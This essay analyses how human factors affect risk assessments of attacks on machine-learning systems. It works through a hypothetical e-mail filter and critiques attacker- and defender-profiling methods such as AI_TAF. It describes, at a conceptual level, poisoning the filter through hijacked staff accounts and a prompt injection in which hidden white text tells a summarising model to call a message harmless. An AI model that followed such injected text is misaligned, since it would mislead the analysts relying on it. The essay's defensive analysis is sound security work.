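# Human factors in the risk assessment of attacks on machine-learning systems

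## Where people enter the security risk assessment of a machine-learning system

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. Unlike ordinary software, which follows rules that a programmer wrote, a machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data. An attacker can therefore also exploit the data the model learns from, the inputs it receives in use, and the outputs it gives back. Organisations that run such systems usually use a risk assessment to decide which attacks to worry about and how much to spend on stopping them. In a risk assessment, somebody lists the threats, rates their likelihood and impact, and picks the ones to treat.

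Human factors are the traits, skills, habits and working conditions through which people affect a machine-learning system's security and the assessment of its risk. A careless engineer makes a system easier to attack, while an overconfident assessor makes it look safer than it is, which does harm if the company bases its budget on the assessment. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) summarised a workshop of security practitioners, researchers and lawyers, and judged that the problems "may be as much social as they are technological". Most of their recommendations concern processes, culture and awareness.

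### An e-mail filter and five ways to attack it

For example, a company might use an e-mail filter that scores every incoming message for spam and phishing and quarantines the worst. Employees can report a message the filter missed or release one it wrongly quarantined. Every Monday two engineers retrain the model on the past week's reports and releases. A security analyst watches the quarantine and handles incidents, and once a year a risk assessor rates the threats to the system.

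Filters like this are among the oldest targets in the field. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces attacks on spam filters back to 2004.

Poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from, so that it later behaves as the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2008 attack in which researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on those messages began to block legitimate mail as well. The researchers made the strong assumption that the attacker knew the algorithm and the training data. But such an attacker would not need a login at this company, because honest employees would label the messages by reporting them as spam. A narrower, targeted version uses a few hijacked staff accounts to release mail from one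 fake supplier, week after week, until the model classifies that supplier's mail as legitimate. Vassilev and colleagues note that monitoring a model's accuracy usually exposes broad degradation, while targeted poisoning is "notoriously challenging to defend against".

In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input that a trained model misjudges, without changing the model itself. These attacks can be simple. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial samples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than use the optimisation methods common in the academic literature.

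In model extraction, an attacker copies or approximates a model by sending queries and recording the answers. Researchers built a copy, or "shadow" model, of Proofpoint's commercial e-mail protection and used what they learned from it to get past the real one. An attacker would copy the company's filter by sending test messages and noting which ones get a reply.

Inference attacks try to reveal information about the training data. A membership inference attack tests whether a particular record was in the training set. A successful one against the filter might reveal that the company has been corresponding with a certain law firm, and that information could be worth money in the weeks before a takeover.

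Prompt injection hides instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. The filter is a plain classifier that follows no instructions, so it is not exposed to this attack. But if the engineers added a language model to summarise reported messages for the analyst, an attacker could include a line of white text instructing the model to describe the message as harmless. This class of attack is growing in importance. NIST (2026) has released a draft of the taxonomy's next edition, open for comment until 18 December, that concentrates on agentic systems (models that act on their own through tools).

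Musser and colleagues point out that vulnerabilities may be short-lived where an organisation updates its models constantly. With weekly retraining, an evasion attack that works one week may fail the next, but each round also gives attackers a new chance to poison the training data.

### The assessment, step by step

For the procedure itself, Breier, Baldwin and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*, point organisations to established methods such as ISO/IEC 27005, an international standard for information security risk. A typical assessment of the filter would run like this:

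1. Assets. The assessor lists what the company could lose: money, the confidentiality of staff mail, working hours that depend on e-mail arriving, and the model itself.
2. Threats. The assessor writes down who might attack, how and why. Breier and colleagues sort attackers by motive (financial gain, espionage, sabotage, revenge, fame) and by means, from hobbyists with little equipment to state-sponsored groups with nearly unlimited resources.
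3. Likelihood. How probable is an attempt in the coming year? The assessor gives poisoning by a fake supplier a threat rating of 3 out of 5. Invoice fraud is common, but this route to it takes patience.
4. Vulnerability. How easily would an attempt succeed against the present defences? The rating is 4, since every release enters the training data and no one reviews it.
5. Impact. One paid false invoice could be large, so the assessor gives another 4. Breier and colleagues also count slower losses, such as departing customers and fines.
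6. Treatment. The company can mitigate the risk (an engineer reviews unusual releases), avoid it (stop training on releases), transfer it (buy insurance) or accept it.

Between the fifth step and the last, many methods combine the ratings into one number. In this example, the number is 3 × 4 × 4 = 48, out of a possible 125.

The five points are ordinal. A 4 is worse than a 3, but nobody has established that the step from 3 to 4 is as big as the step from 1 to 2, or that a 4 is twice as bad as a 2. So a score of 48 is not a probability, and a risk that scores 24 is not necessarily half as bad as one that scores 48.

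Even the ranking can depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers for the levels. The assessor might rate evasion at threat 5, vulnerability 5 and impact 2, because attempts arrive daily and often succeed but mostly let in advertising. Evasion then scores 5 × 5 × 2 = 50, just above poisoning at 3 × 4 × 4 = 48. But the assessor could instead number the impact levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which is at least as sensible if each level stands for about double the loss of the one below. With the same judgments, evasion still scores 50, but poisoning rises to 3 × 4 × 8 = 96.

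Some comparisons between risks do not depend on the numbers chosen for the levels. If model extraction scores 2, 3 and 3, poisoning is higher on every scale, so its product is higher under any positive numbering that keeps the levels in order. But when one risk is higher on one scale and lower on another, ranking them by product relies on arithmetic that nobody has justified.

Multiplication also magnifies small disagreements between people. A colleague who rates every question one point lower than the original assessor gets 2 × 3 × 3 = 18, and one who rates every question one point higher gets 4 × 5 × 5 = 100. The original score of 48 is usable as a rough label meaning "look at this fairly soon", but for little more than that.

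### Four places where people come in

Assessors account for the attacker's skill and motive in the threat rating. Participants in the workshop that Musser and colleagues describe expected attacks to be most common where beating a model brings clear financial or strategic gain, which makes an attack by a fake supplier one of the more likely. Skill is harder to judge, but the cropped and blurred phishing pages suggest that an assessor who assumes the attacker is a gifted mathematician will rate the likelihood of an attack too low.

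The builders' choices mainly affect the vulnerability rating. Breier and colleagues propose questions for each stage of a model's life, including whether the data came from trustworthy sources and whether authorised staff labelled it. For this filter, everyone with a mailbox labels the data. The two engineers chose this arrangement, probably because it was cheap and kept the filter current, and it exposed the filter to poisoning more than any weakness in the algorithm did.

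The next factor is the vigilance of operators and defenders, who run and protect the system from day to day. The analyst might notice that three accounts keep releasing mail from the same unknown supplier, or might let this continue because the filter is usually right. Psychologists call the second response automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Vigilant people lower vulnerability when they stop an attack and lower impact when they catch one early. Breier and colleagues adopt a four-part checklist for security controls and link only its last part, whether users follow the operating procedures, to human factors. That seems too narrow, because whether a control exists and works correctly also depends on what the engineers built and how well they tested it.

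Finally, the assessor's judgement goes into all three ratings. The assessor at first changes only the estimate of the risk, whereas the attacker, the builders and the defenders change the risk itself.

### Two meanings of bias

"Bias" has several meanings in writing on AI. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a 2023 framework for managing AI risk, separates systemic bias (in institutions and their norms), computational and statistical bias (in datasets and algorithms) and human-cognitive bias (in how people perceive information and fill the gaps). If nearly all the filter's training reports come from English-speaking staff, it may block too much honest mail in Polish. That is a statistical bias, and it would exist even if everyone involved reasoned perfectly. A cognitive bias is a systematic error in human judgement. Statistical and cognitive biases can reinforce each other, since people's assumptions enter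 a model through its design, and NIST warns that under some conditions a model amplifies the biases of the people who work with it.

Optimism bias and anchoring are two of the four cognitive biases that matter most for the ratings. Optimism bias is the tendency to think misfortune is more likely to happen to other people than to oneself. For example, the engineers agree that attackers poison filters but are sure they would notice if it happened to theirs. Anchoring is the tendency to keep a judgement too close to the first number seen. For example, poisoning was rated 2 in last year's register, so the assessor raises it only to 3 when the evidence supports a 4.

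Availability bias means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. After a week of news about a phishing wave, the assessor scores evasion 5 but poisoning only 1, because nobody in the office has knowingly seen a poisoning attack. Confirmation bias means looking for evidence that fits what one already believes. An analyst who thinks the filter is working well checks its overall accuracy, which a fake supplier barely changes, and does not check the log of who released what.

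A rating of 3 that should have been a 4 may be the result of bias, bad luck or missing information. Telling these causes apart takes many ratings and some record of what happened afterwards, and a company with one assessor and one assessment a year has neither.

### What NIST and ISO ask about people

NIST's framework is voluntary, and its recommendations about people are mostly organisational. NIST wants organisations to document who is responsible for AI risk, train those people, make executives answerable for the decisions, and define the roles of the humans who oversee AI systems. In the companion Playbook, NIST also asks organisations to identify whether a system will support or replace human decisions. In an appendix to the framework, NIST acknowledges that people bring individual and group biases to every stage of a system's life, and suggests collecting data on how often, and why,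 people overrule a system's output. The company could do that now by counting the filter verdicts that the analyst reverses. But NIST describes the framework as non-prescriptive, and leaves the company to decide how a reversal rate of two per cent should alter a vulnerability rating of 4.

According to a notice on the web edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the framework is being revised, and the White House has told the agency to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects. The provision on oversight roles is under the heading on workforce diversity, so it may at least have to move. The advice to have diverse teams make risk decisions, which NIST gives partly to expose hidden assumptions, seems more likely to be removed.

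NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), a bulletin of 22 October, announces a revised draft of guidance on technology risk. The draft gives more space to risk culture and covers workforce decisions based on the risk register, the organisation's list of rated risks. An assessor's errors can therefore affect staffing and, through it, the security of the system. If the register understates the risk of poisoning, for example, the company hires no second analyst, and the filter becomes more vulnerable to poisoning.

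Kioskli, Ramfos and colleagues (2024) write in *Optimizing AI System Security* that ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, and ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security management, both emphasise integrating human factors. They cite a 2018 ISO text but quote no clause, and they are themselves arguing for a method built on human profiles. Their summary gives reason to think that the standards allow for human factors, but it does not show that they explain how to measure them.

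### Four views and the questions between them

There are four kinds of proposal for closing that gap. Kioskli and colleagues want to profile the traits, skills and motives of attackers and defenders and use the profiles to adjust the risk rating, as the AI_TAF method does. Others want to correct the expert judgement by training assessors to give well-calibrated probabilities or by replacing their ordinal scales with explicit estimates. A third group would change the task and the organisation, arguing that workload, procedures and incentives cause more errors than personality does. A fourth would start with exposure and attack cost, so that the company establishes who can write to the training data and what an attack would cost the attacker before it considers anyone's personal characteristics.

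Four questions of fact divide them:

- Do the people who build and run these systems misjudge the risk, and in which direction?
- Do personal profiles predict how well someone will make security judgements?
- How much protection does a human operator's attention give?
- Do structured and automated assessments estimate risk better than an assessor with a five-point scale?

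## The case for scoring defenders and attackers

Suppose two companies run the same e-mail filter with the same security controls. At one, an analyst reads the log of released messages every morning, and the attackers are ordinary spammers. At the other, nobody has opened the log for months, and invoice fraudsters already control three staff mailboxes. An assessor who rates vulnerability by counting controls would give both filters the same score.

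Kitty Kioskli, Nineta Polemi and their colleagues have argued since 2020 that risk ratings should take people into account, because defenders differ in how well they would spot an attack and attackers differ in how well they would carry one out. The group wants assessors to profile both sides and turn each profile into a score that changes the risk rating.

In *Challenges and efforts in managing AI trustworthiness risks*, Polemi, Praça and colleagues (2024) reviewed the main frameworks for AI risk and found no metrics for human or social threats. NIST, the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA and MITRE (a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques) all publish detailed accounts of technical threats, but these often leave out the psychology and behaviour of attackers. ISO has published guidance on social responsibility and on the ethics of AI, but nobody has built it into the phases of AI risk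 management.

Sánchez and de Rijke, who reviewed papers from two AI ethics conferences, also describe research on trustworthy AI as often techno-centric. This gives some outside support to the complaint by Polemi and colleagues that human factors are neglected. There is less outside support for their proposal to profile defenders and attackers. They write that early research suggests profiles make risk estimates more accurate, but the studies of attacker profiling they cite are by Kioskli and Polemi themselves.

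### From Fogg's model to an attacker profile

The profiles start from a model of behaviour by the researcher B. J. Fogg. As Kioskli, Mouratidis and Polemi (2023), in *Bringing Humans at the Core of Cybersecurity*, present it, the likelihood of a behaviour (B) is the product of motivation (M), ability (A) and a trigger (T):

B = M × A × T

Because the factors multiply, the behaviour does not happen if any of them is zero. The fraudsters want the money from a false invoice (motivation) and have three hijacked mailboxes (ability), but they may not attack the filter until they discover that released messages go straight into its training data (trigger). The model also applies to defenders. An analyst may want to check the release log and know how to do it, but still not check it because nothing prompts them to. A weekly reminder would then help more than another training course.

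Kioskli and Polemi (2022), in *Estimating Attackers’ Profiles Results in More Realistic Vulnerability Severity Scores*, fill out the model for attackers with five groups of traits:

- Personality, including extraversion, conscientiousness and openness.
- Social and behavioural traits, such as being manipulative or having few conventional relationships.
- Technical skills and resources, such as programming, penetration testing and computing power.
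- Motivation, which may be political, personal, social or philosophical.
- Triggers, such as a vulnerable system, a human error or a maintenance problem.

The table also has a column for soft skills, such as attention to detail. The list of motives omits money, unless it counts as a personal motive. This omission is odd because the list has to cover invoice fraud.

The score depends on the share of these traits that an attacker has. An attacker with more than 96 per cent is "sophisticated" and scores 10. An "experienced" attacker (80 to 95 per cent) scores 8, a "moderate" one (21 to 79 per cent) scores 5, a "basic" one (5 to 20 per cent) scores 2, and anyone below that is "insufficient" and scores 0. The moderate band is so wide that an attacker with a quarter of the traits scores the same as one with three quarters.

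A company rarely knows who is attacking it, let alone what they are like. *A Practical Human-Centric Risk Management (HRM) Methodology* (Kioskli, Seralidou and Polemi, 2024) has a fuller version of the trait table, which gives happiness and enjoying a busy life as examples of extraversion. The company could perhaps infer from the fake supplier's messages that the sender is patient and manipulative, but it could hardly infer that the sender is happy. In the review record of the journal version, a reviewer asked how assessors would arrive at concrete values. Kioskli, Seralidou and Polemi (2025) replied that assessors would rate each trait from 1 to 5 using historical data, threat intelligence and "crowd-sourced insights". That seems workable for technical skill and resources, which leave traces in an attack, but it is much less convincing for personality.

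### Letting the attacker change a CVSS score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a security weakness from 0 to 10. Version 3.1, which Kioskli and Polemi use, has three groups of metrics. Base metrics describe the weakness itself and stay the same everywhere. Temporal metrics reflect changes over time, such as the publication of attack code. Environmental metrics let an analyst adapt the score to one organisation, for example because the affected machine is especially important there.

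Kioskli and Polemi object that CVSS assumes a highly skilled attacker and ignores all other human factors. As a result, small firms pay for protection against people who will never attack them. They write that a small games company should expect sophisticated attackers, while a local fashion shop will probably face basic ones. They propose to treat the expected attacker as part of the environment and use the attacker's profile to set two of the environmental metrics. These are privileges required, which is the level of access an attacker needs beforehand, and user interaction, which is whether someone else has to do something, such as open a file.

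Both metrics affect the score through its exploitability term:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Each metric has a fixed numerical value, and a higher value means an easier attack. In Kioskli and Polemi's example, attack vector is 0.55 (the attacker needs local access), attack complexity is 0.77 (low), and the impact part of the score comes to 4.71. The example concerns a weakness whose effects spread beyond the component that contains it. For such weaknesses the score is 1.08 × (impact + exploitability), rounded up to one decimal place, if the temporal metrics are left at their defaults. Only the attacker varies:

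| Expected attacker | Privileges required | User interaction | Exploitability | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | None (0.85) | None (0.85) | 2.52 | 7.9 |
| Moderate | Low (0.68) | Required (0.62) | 1.47 | 6.7 |
| Basic | Not defined (0.50) | Not defined (0.62) | 1.08 | 6.3 |

In CVSS, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high" and those from 4.0 to 6.9 are "medium". A company that fixes only high-severity weaknesses would therefore fix this one only if it expected a sophisticated attacker.

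In the last row, Kioskli and Polemi choose "not defined" because a basic attacker cannot exploit the weakness at all, but in CVSS "not defined" means keeping the base value. The base values in this example happen to be strict (high privileges and interaction required), so the score comes out lowest, as intended. For a weakness that needs no privileges and no interaction, the same rule would give the basic attacker 7.9 and the moderate attacker 6.7, so the less capable attacker would produce the higher score. Setting fixed values for the basic attacker would solve this.

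These two metrics may well also be the wrong place to record an attacker's skill. If a weakness can only be exploited from an administrator's account, every attacker needs that account, however skilled. A skilled attacker is more likely to get hold of it, but an assessor can record this in the likelihood rating without changing what the CVSS metrics mean. Kioskli and Polemi could answer that the environmental metrics exist to adapt a score to local conditions, which include the local attackers. Even so, their example shows only that a profile can change the score. They do not compare the three scores with attacks on real companies, so the "more realistic" in their title remains a hypothesis.

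### Adding the defender

In 2023 Kioskli and colleagues turned to defenders, asking how the strength of their profile and their psychological resilience should influence the vulnerability score. They had reasons to expect some effect. Criminals design ransomware to stress its victims, for instance, and a stressed incident handler may concentrate on the ransom demand and neglect the rest of the attack. Handlers may also disagree about how much harm an attack has done. They need a shared idea of fairness to decide how far poisoned data has made a model unfair. But the researchers knew of no studies on how operators' profiles affect attention, objectivity or decision-making in security work. They proposed simulations to collect the data and left open how the score should account for defenders.

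A year later the group proposed ways to gather the information. In *Towards a Human-Centric AI Trustworthiness Risk Management Framework*, Kioskli, Bishop and colleagues (2024) applied Fogg's model and the five trait groups to the users of AI systems. They planned to collect the users' profiles anonymously in workshops. In their separate 2024 proposal on adversarial machine learning, Kioskli and colleagues suggested a chatbot for defenders and "digital clones" for attackers.

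The chatbot would question security staff about how well they can defend the machine-learning system and what matters most to the business that uses it. At the company with the e-mail filter, it might ask the analyst what they would do if three accounts kept releasing mail from the same unknown supplier. It might also ask whether a day without e-mail would cost the company more than a false invoice. An assessor could ask the same questions in person, but a chatbot could ask them often, so that the profile did not go a year without an update.

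A digital clone is a machine-learning model that imitates an attacker. The researchers would train it through "cyber-social exercises", which involve potential attackers and defenders in simulated attacks and face-to-face interviews. The clone would learn from the participants' means, motives and decisions, then help predict how a similar person might attack a given system. Explainable AI (techniques that make a model's reasoning easier to follow) would search the system for weaknesses. The assessor would combine both kinds of information, apply controls and repeat the cycle until the risk was acceptable.

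The proposal is a concept, and the group reported no test of either tool. The harder problem is with the clones, which can only be as realistic as the participants. People who agree to an interview about how they would poison a spam filter are probably students and security professionals, and their motives and patience may have little in common with a fraud gang's.

By December 2024 the group also had an answer to the question about the score. In the HRM method, Kioskli and colleagues multiply the usual risk by the attacker's profile score (AP) and divide it by the profile score of the system's users (UP):

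Risk = threat × vulnerability × impact × AP × 1/UP

UP is the lowest score among the users who interact with the system. The poisoning risk to the e-mail filter was 3 × 4 × 4 = 48. With an experienced attacker (8) and a weakest user who is moderate (5), it becomes 48 × 8 / 5 = 76.8. If the weakest user is basic (2), it becomes 192. At this company everyone with a mailbox helps to label the training data, so UP is the lowest score on the whole staff. If that score is 0, the formula divides by zero and gives no answer. If the attacker scores 0, the risk is zero however bad the consequences would be. Starting the scale at 1 would avoid both results, but the rating would still depend heavily on a single employee's questionnaire.

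A reviewer of the journal version asked why an attacker in the worked example had a skill level of 6 and who had decided this. Kioskli and colleagues answered that IT security professionals set the skill level and security analysts set the motive. In a passage added to their conclusions, they also conceded that the accuracy of the profiles depends heavily on the quality of the data and the reliability of the psychological evaluations.

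### The six phases of AI_TAF

Seralidou, Kioskli and colleagues (2025), in *AI_TAF*, replaced the multiplication by profile scores with a simpler adjustment and built a complete procedure around it. AI_TAF stands for AI Trustworthiness Assessment Framework. It covers fairness and explainability as well as security, and it follows the general steps of ISO/IEC 27005. The assessor goes through six phases and repeats them for each stage of a system's life:

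1. Cartography. The assessor lists the system's components, the controls already in place and the team that owns each component. The assessor also rates how critical the system is and gives each team a maturity score. If the organisation has good intelligence about its attackers, the assessor scores their sophistication as well.
2. Threat assessment. Each threat gets a rating from 1 to 5 for how often it occurs. Once in ten years is a 1, once in two years a 3 and twice a year a 5.
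3. Impact assessment. The assessor rates the damage to each relevant aspect of trustworthiness, such as robustness or fairness, and takes the average.
4. Vulnerability assessment. This rating depends on the share of the available controls that the organisation has put in place. If it has none, vulnerability is 5. If it has more than 80 per cent, vulnerability is 1.
5. Risk assessment. The assessor multiplies the three ratings and adjusts the result for the people involved.
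6. Risk management. The organisation chooses technical controls and "social" ones, such as training, mentoring or tighter access rules for a weak team.

The maturity score comes from a questionnaire with separate versions for technical and non-technical staff. It covers proactivity, responsibility, ethics, innovation, resilience, collaboration, technical proficiency and compliance. A risk manager rates how well a set of statements describes the team, weights each dimension by its importance to the organisation and averages the results. The team then falls into one of five levels: low, medium, substantial, high or very high.

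In the fifth phase, a product of 1 to 24 is a low risk, 25 to 50 is medium, 51 to 75 is high and anything above that is very high. If the assessor has scored only the team, the rule is:

- If the team's maturity is medium or better, lower the risk by one level.
- If the team's maturity is below medium, raise the risk by one level.

If the assessor has also scored the attackers, the final risk depends on a comparison:

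- If the team's maturity equals the attackers' sophistication, the final risk is the original risk.
- If the team scores higher than the attackers, the final risk is one level below the original.
- If the attackers score higher than the team, the final risk is one level above the original.

The idea behind these rules is sensible, because a vulnerability rating that counts controls does not measure how well people use them. Two companies may both have a procedure for reviewing unusual releases, but an engineer at one reads each message while an engineer at the other approves them all without reading them. The maturity score is meant to capture this difference. However, it may count some things twice, since a mature team has usually put more controls in place and so already has a lower vulnerability rating.

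### The online shop's chatbot

Seralidou and colleagues illustrate the method with a small online shop whose chatbot answers customers' questions and processes orders. The chatbot's only administrator has a high maturity score. Criminal investigations of past incidents indicate that the attackers' sophistication is very high. The shop's management has decided to treat very high risks now and high risks next year, and to accept the rest.

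The table below uses the ratings from the paper's summary of the example. Its last column gives the result if the comparison with the attackers starts from the risk already adjusted for the team.

| Threat | Threat × vulnerability × impact | Level of the product | Final level as published | Final level starting from the adjusted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 | Very high | Very high | Very high |
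| Data poisoning | 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 | Very high | Very high | Very high |
| Evasion | 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 | Low | Medium | Low |
| Model extraction | 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 | Medium | Very high | Medium |
| Model inversion | 1 × 4 × 4 = 16 | Low | Medium | Low |
| Inherited bias | 1 × 5 × 4 = 20 | Low | Medium | Low |
| Overloading | 2 × 5 × 3 = 30 | Medium | Substantial | Medium |

Manipulation here means feeding the chatbot deceptive inputs or prompts, and model inversion means recovering private training data from its answers. Manipulation has the highest possible score, and the shop has none of the controls against it. But the administrator's good maturity score lowers the risk from very high to high, so the shop would postpone treating it until next year. Only the information about the attackers raises it back to very high. AI_TAF makes that information optional, and most small shops have no criminal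 investigation files to consult, so a shop like this one would often leave the risk at high.

The published formula for the final risk starts from the original product, without the adjustment for the team. The administrator scores one level below the attackers, so the final risk is one level above the original unless the original is already at the top of the scale. If the comparison started from the adjusted risk, the administrator's score would lower every risk by one level and the attackers' score would raise it again. Profiling the people would then leave all seven risks at the levels set by the technical assessment.

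Both readings are defensible. The published formula avoids counting the team's maturity twice, and the assessor can treat the simpler rule as a fallback for cases with no data on attackers. But Seralidou and colleagues describe the comparison as a further refinement of the risk, which suggests that it should build on the earlier step. A company would have to choose one reading before using the method, because the choice changes five of the seven results.

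The example also contains some slips. Model extraction has a product of 32, which is a medium risk on the paper's scale, but the paper labels it very high. The shop would therefore spend money this year on a threat that it could postpone or accept under its own rules. The scale for products has four levels, but the final results include a fifth, "substantial", between medium and high. The shop would postpone the risk if one level above medium is "high", as on the four-level scale, and accept it if that level is "substantial", as on the five-level scale.

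The vulnerability ratings do not match either. The fourth phase gives the chatbot a vulnerability rating of 3 for poisoning and 5 for evasion, but the summary uses 4 and 3. With the earlier ratings, poisoning would score 60 and drop to high, while evasion would score 40 and rise to medium. A spreadsheet would catch errors like these. They do not count against the idea of profiling, but they make the example a poor guide for a company that wants to copy it.

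### The method applied to the e-mail filter

AI_TAF has conditions that the e-mail filter does not meet. Seralidou and colleagues assume that the digital infrastructure is secure and that the data sources are certified, which ensures the integrity of the training data and minimises threats such as poisoning. Taken literally, this assumption removes most of the poisoning risk before anyone has scored a team or an attacker, although the chatbot example still includes poisoning and gives it the highest threat rating. The filter learns from whatever employees report and release, and nobody certifies that data. The company could meet the condition by having an engineer check every release before retraining, but that is one of the treatments the assessment should help it decide on.

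Suppose the company carries on regardless. The fake-supplier attack keeps its ratings of 3, 4 and 4, and its product of 48 is a medium risk. The attackers are patient and organised but no great technicians, so the assessor puts their sophistication at substantial, the middle of the five levels. On the four-level risk scale, the results for different teams are as follows:

| Maturity of the team | Risk adjusted for the team only | Final risk by the published formula | Final risk starting from the adjusted risk |
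|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | High | Very high |
| Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Substantial | Low | Medium | Low |
| High | Low | Low | Below low |
| Very high | Low | Low | Below low |

In the column for the team alone, moving from low to medium maturity lowers the risk two levels, from high to low, with no neutral result in between. If the company rounds the questionnaire average to the nearest whole level, a team that averages 1.4 is low and one that averages 1.5 is medium, so one changed answer could raise a team's level. The same reduction in risk is much harder to achieve with security controls. With threat at 3 and impact at 4, the product falls from high to low only when vulnerability drops from 5 to 2. On AI_TAF's scale, this means going from no controls to more than 60 per cent of those available.

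The boundary is also in a strange place. Despite its name, "medium" is the second-lowest of five levels. Seralidou and colleagues describe a medium team as having "significant gaps" in its maturity, and recommend intensive workshops and strict limits on its access. Yet their rule lowers the risk for such a team as much as for an excellent one. Four of the five possible scores reduce the risk, so a company that scores its team will usually get a lower risk rating than one that does not. Leaving the risk unchanged for medium teams would remove the two-level jump and stop the rule from lowering the risk for teams with significant gaps.

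The published comparison with attackers works better because the risk falls one level at a time, from high to medium to low, as the team improves. But the two rules can contradict each other. For a medium team, the first rule gives a low risk and the second a high one, even though the only change is that the company has added an estimate of how sophisticated its attackers are.

It is also unclear whose maturity the company should score. AI_TAF assigns each component to an owner, and the two engineers who retrain the model are the obvious choice. But the fake supplier succeeds through hijacked staff accounts and an inattentive analyst. The engineers might score very well on technical proficiency and ethics while the people this attack depends on are not scored.

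Finally, in AI_TAF the assessor assigns the scores after workshops, with the consensus of the teams that own the components. The teams therefore have a say in a number that can make their own system look safer. Overconfident engineers will probably agree to a high score, which lowers the official risk, so the method builds in the optimism bias it ought to correct. ATC, a Greek technology company that employs one of Kioskli's co-authors, acknowledges a related problem in trustworthiness assessments, where translating a company's goals and constraints into measurable indicators relies heavily on user input, which may be biased.

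### A heuristic for ranking

Seralidou and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They describe the risk score as an ordinal index for setting priorities, not a probability, and call the one-level adjustment a "heuristic correction". They also keep the separate ratings in the report, so that readers can distinguish a frequent but harmless threat (5 × 4 × 1) from a rare but serious one (1 × 4 × 5), although both products are 20. Risk owners should look at these ratings before deciding what to do.

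The last point is the most useful. A manager who sees "threat 5, vulnerability 5, impact 5, team high" is unlikely to postpone treatment for a year, whatever the adjusted level. The argument that profiles help rank risks is weaker. In the chatbot example, one administrator owns the only component and all seven threats come from the same attackers, so the correct adjustment is the same for every threat and cannot change their order. It can still change whether a risk is treated, postponed or accepted, and its size matters a great deal for that decision. Profiles can change the ranking only when different teams own different components, for example if the engineers own the training data and the analyst owns the quarantine.

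Seralidou and colleagues say that the scoring of teams is still heuristic and needs empirical validation. They plan to pilot their framework in real projects, compare it with other frameworks and apply it to high-risk systems in fields such as health care. Related work has continued in *trustSense*, where Kioskli, Fotis and colleagues describe a questionnaire on human oversight, and in a master's thesis supervised by Polemi. The thesis, Chatzisavva's *Human-centric risk assessment for digital infrastructures* (2026), combines psychosocial variables with technical vulnerability metrics, compares the result with other frameworks in a maritime case study and includes a survey of seafarers. A case study can show whether an assessor can use such a method, but to find out whether a maturity score should move a risk by one level, or by two, researchers would need to follow many teams with similar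 controls and count the successful attacks.

Until someone does this, the company with the e-mail filter would do better to write the team's and attackers' scores next to the 48 than to use them to change it. A low score for the analyst's vigilance would still be a good reason to have someone else look at the release log.

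## The case for replacing or calibrating expert opinion

One assessor gave poisoning the e-mail filter a score of 48, and a slightly stricter or more lenient colleague would have reached a very different number. Profiling the team and its attackers does not solve this problem, because someone has to rate those people too.

Some researchers therefore regard the assessor's own judgement as the most important human factor, and want to treat it like a measuring instrument. The assessor should use observable facts in place of judgement where possible. Otherwise, the assessor should state a probability, and the company should check over time how often events assigned that probability happen.

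### Sixty-four observable factors

Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, propose breaking likelihood and impact down into 64 factors that an assessor can document or verify. They sort the factors into seven categories: security and control, data, perception and understanding, ethics and human rights, the model, business and law, and third parties. Poisoning and evasion belong to the data category, where the impact factors include the sensitivity of the data and the likelihood factors include the quality of the sources.

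Impact factors affect how much damage follows if something goes wrong, while likelihood factors make it more likely that something will. When a characteristic affects both, Murphy and Matthews split it in two. For example, they divide system complexity into the system's autonomy (an impact factor, because a system that nobody supervises can do more damage when it fails) and the model's complexity (a likelihood factor).

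To turn factors into ratings, they offer a rule of thumb. A rating starts at 1, and each relevant factor adds one level on the five-point scale. In their example, the exposure of sensitive data has three impact factors (many users, very sensitive data and very valuable data), so its impact is at least 4. They suggest combining the ratings like this, with control effectiveness also rated from 1 to 5:

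risk = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5)

For the e-mail filter, an assessor could replace "how likely is poisoning?" with five questions:

| Question | Where to check | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can people outside the engineering team add labelled messages to the training data? | Settings of the training system | Yes, everyone with a mailbox can |
| Do releases enter the training data without review? | Monday's retraining procedure | Yes |
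| Did anyone hijack a staff mailbox in the past year? | Incident log | No |
| Can releases from three accounts make the filter accept an unknown sender? | A test on a copy of the filter | Yes |
| Can several accounts release mail from the same new sender without setting off an alarm? | Settings of the quarantine | Yes |

Two assessors would probably agree on all five answers, but they would be less likely to agree on a rating out of 5. If a fraud later succeeds, the company can also check which answer was wrong or which question was missing.

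But the assessor still relies on judgement when adding up the answers. Four of the five are yes, so likelihood is 1 + 4 = 5, the top of the scale. If the company then discovered that fraudsters had hijacked a mailbox last month, the rating could not rise, even though this would be the most alarming answer of the five. The rule gives a hijacked mailbox the same weight as a missing alarm. The rating also depends on the number of questions, so an assessor can add a level by splitting one question into two, without learning anything new.

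Murphy and Matthews expect small overlaps between factors to matter little because the scoring is additive. That seems optimistic on a scale with only five levels. If counting one fact twice raises likelihood from 3 to 4, the final score rises by a third. An assessor of the filter could easily count the lack of review twice, as a likelihood factor and as a reason to rate the controls as ineffective. Another weakness of the formula is that a control effectiveness of 5 reduces the risk to zero, however bad the other ratings are.

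They answer that eliminating subjective judgement is neither possible nor desirable, and that they only want to remove the unnecessary part. They let assessors give partial weight to factors that only partly apply. Ideally, they write, assessors would base the ratings mainly on their expertise and knowledge of the particular system, with the factors as support. This concedes a good deal, but critics can still see the company's judgements about factors and weights and object to them, because the company makes those judgements once, in writing, and applies them to every system.

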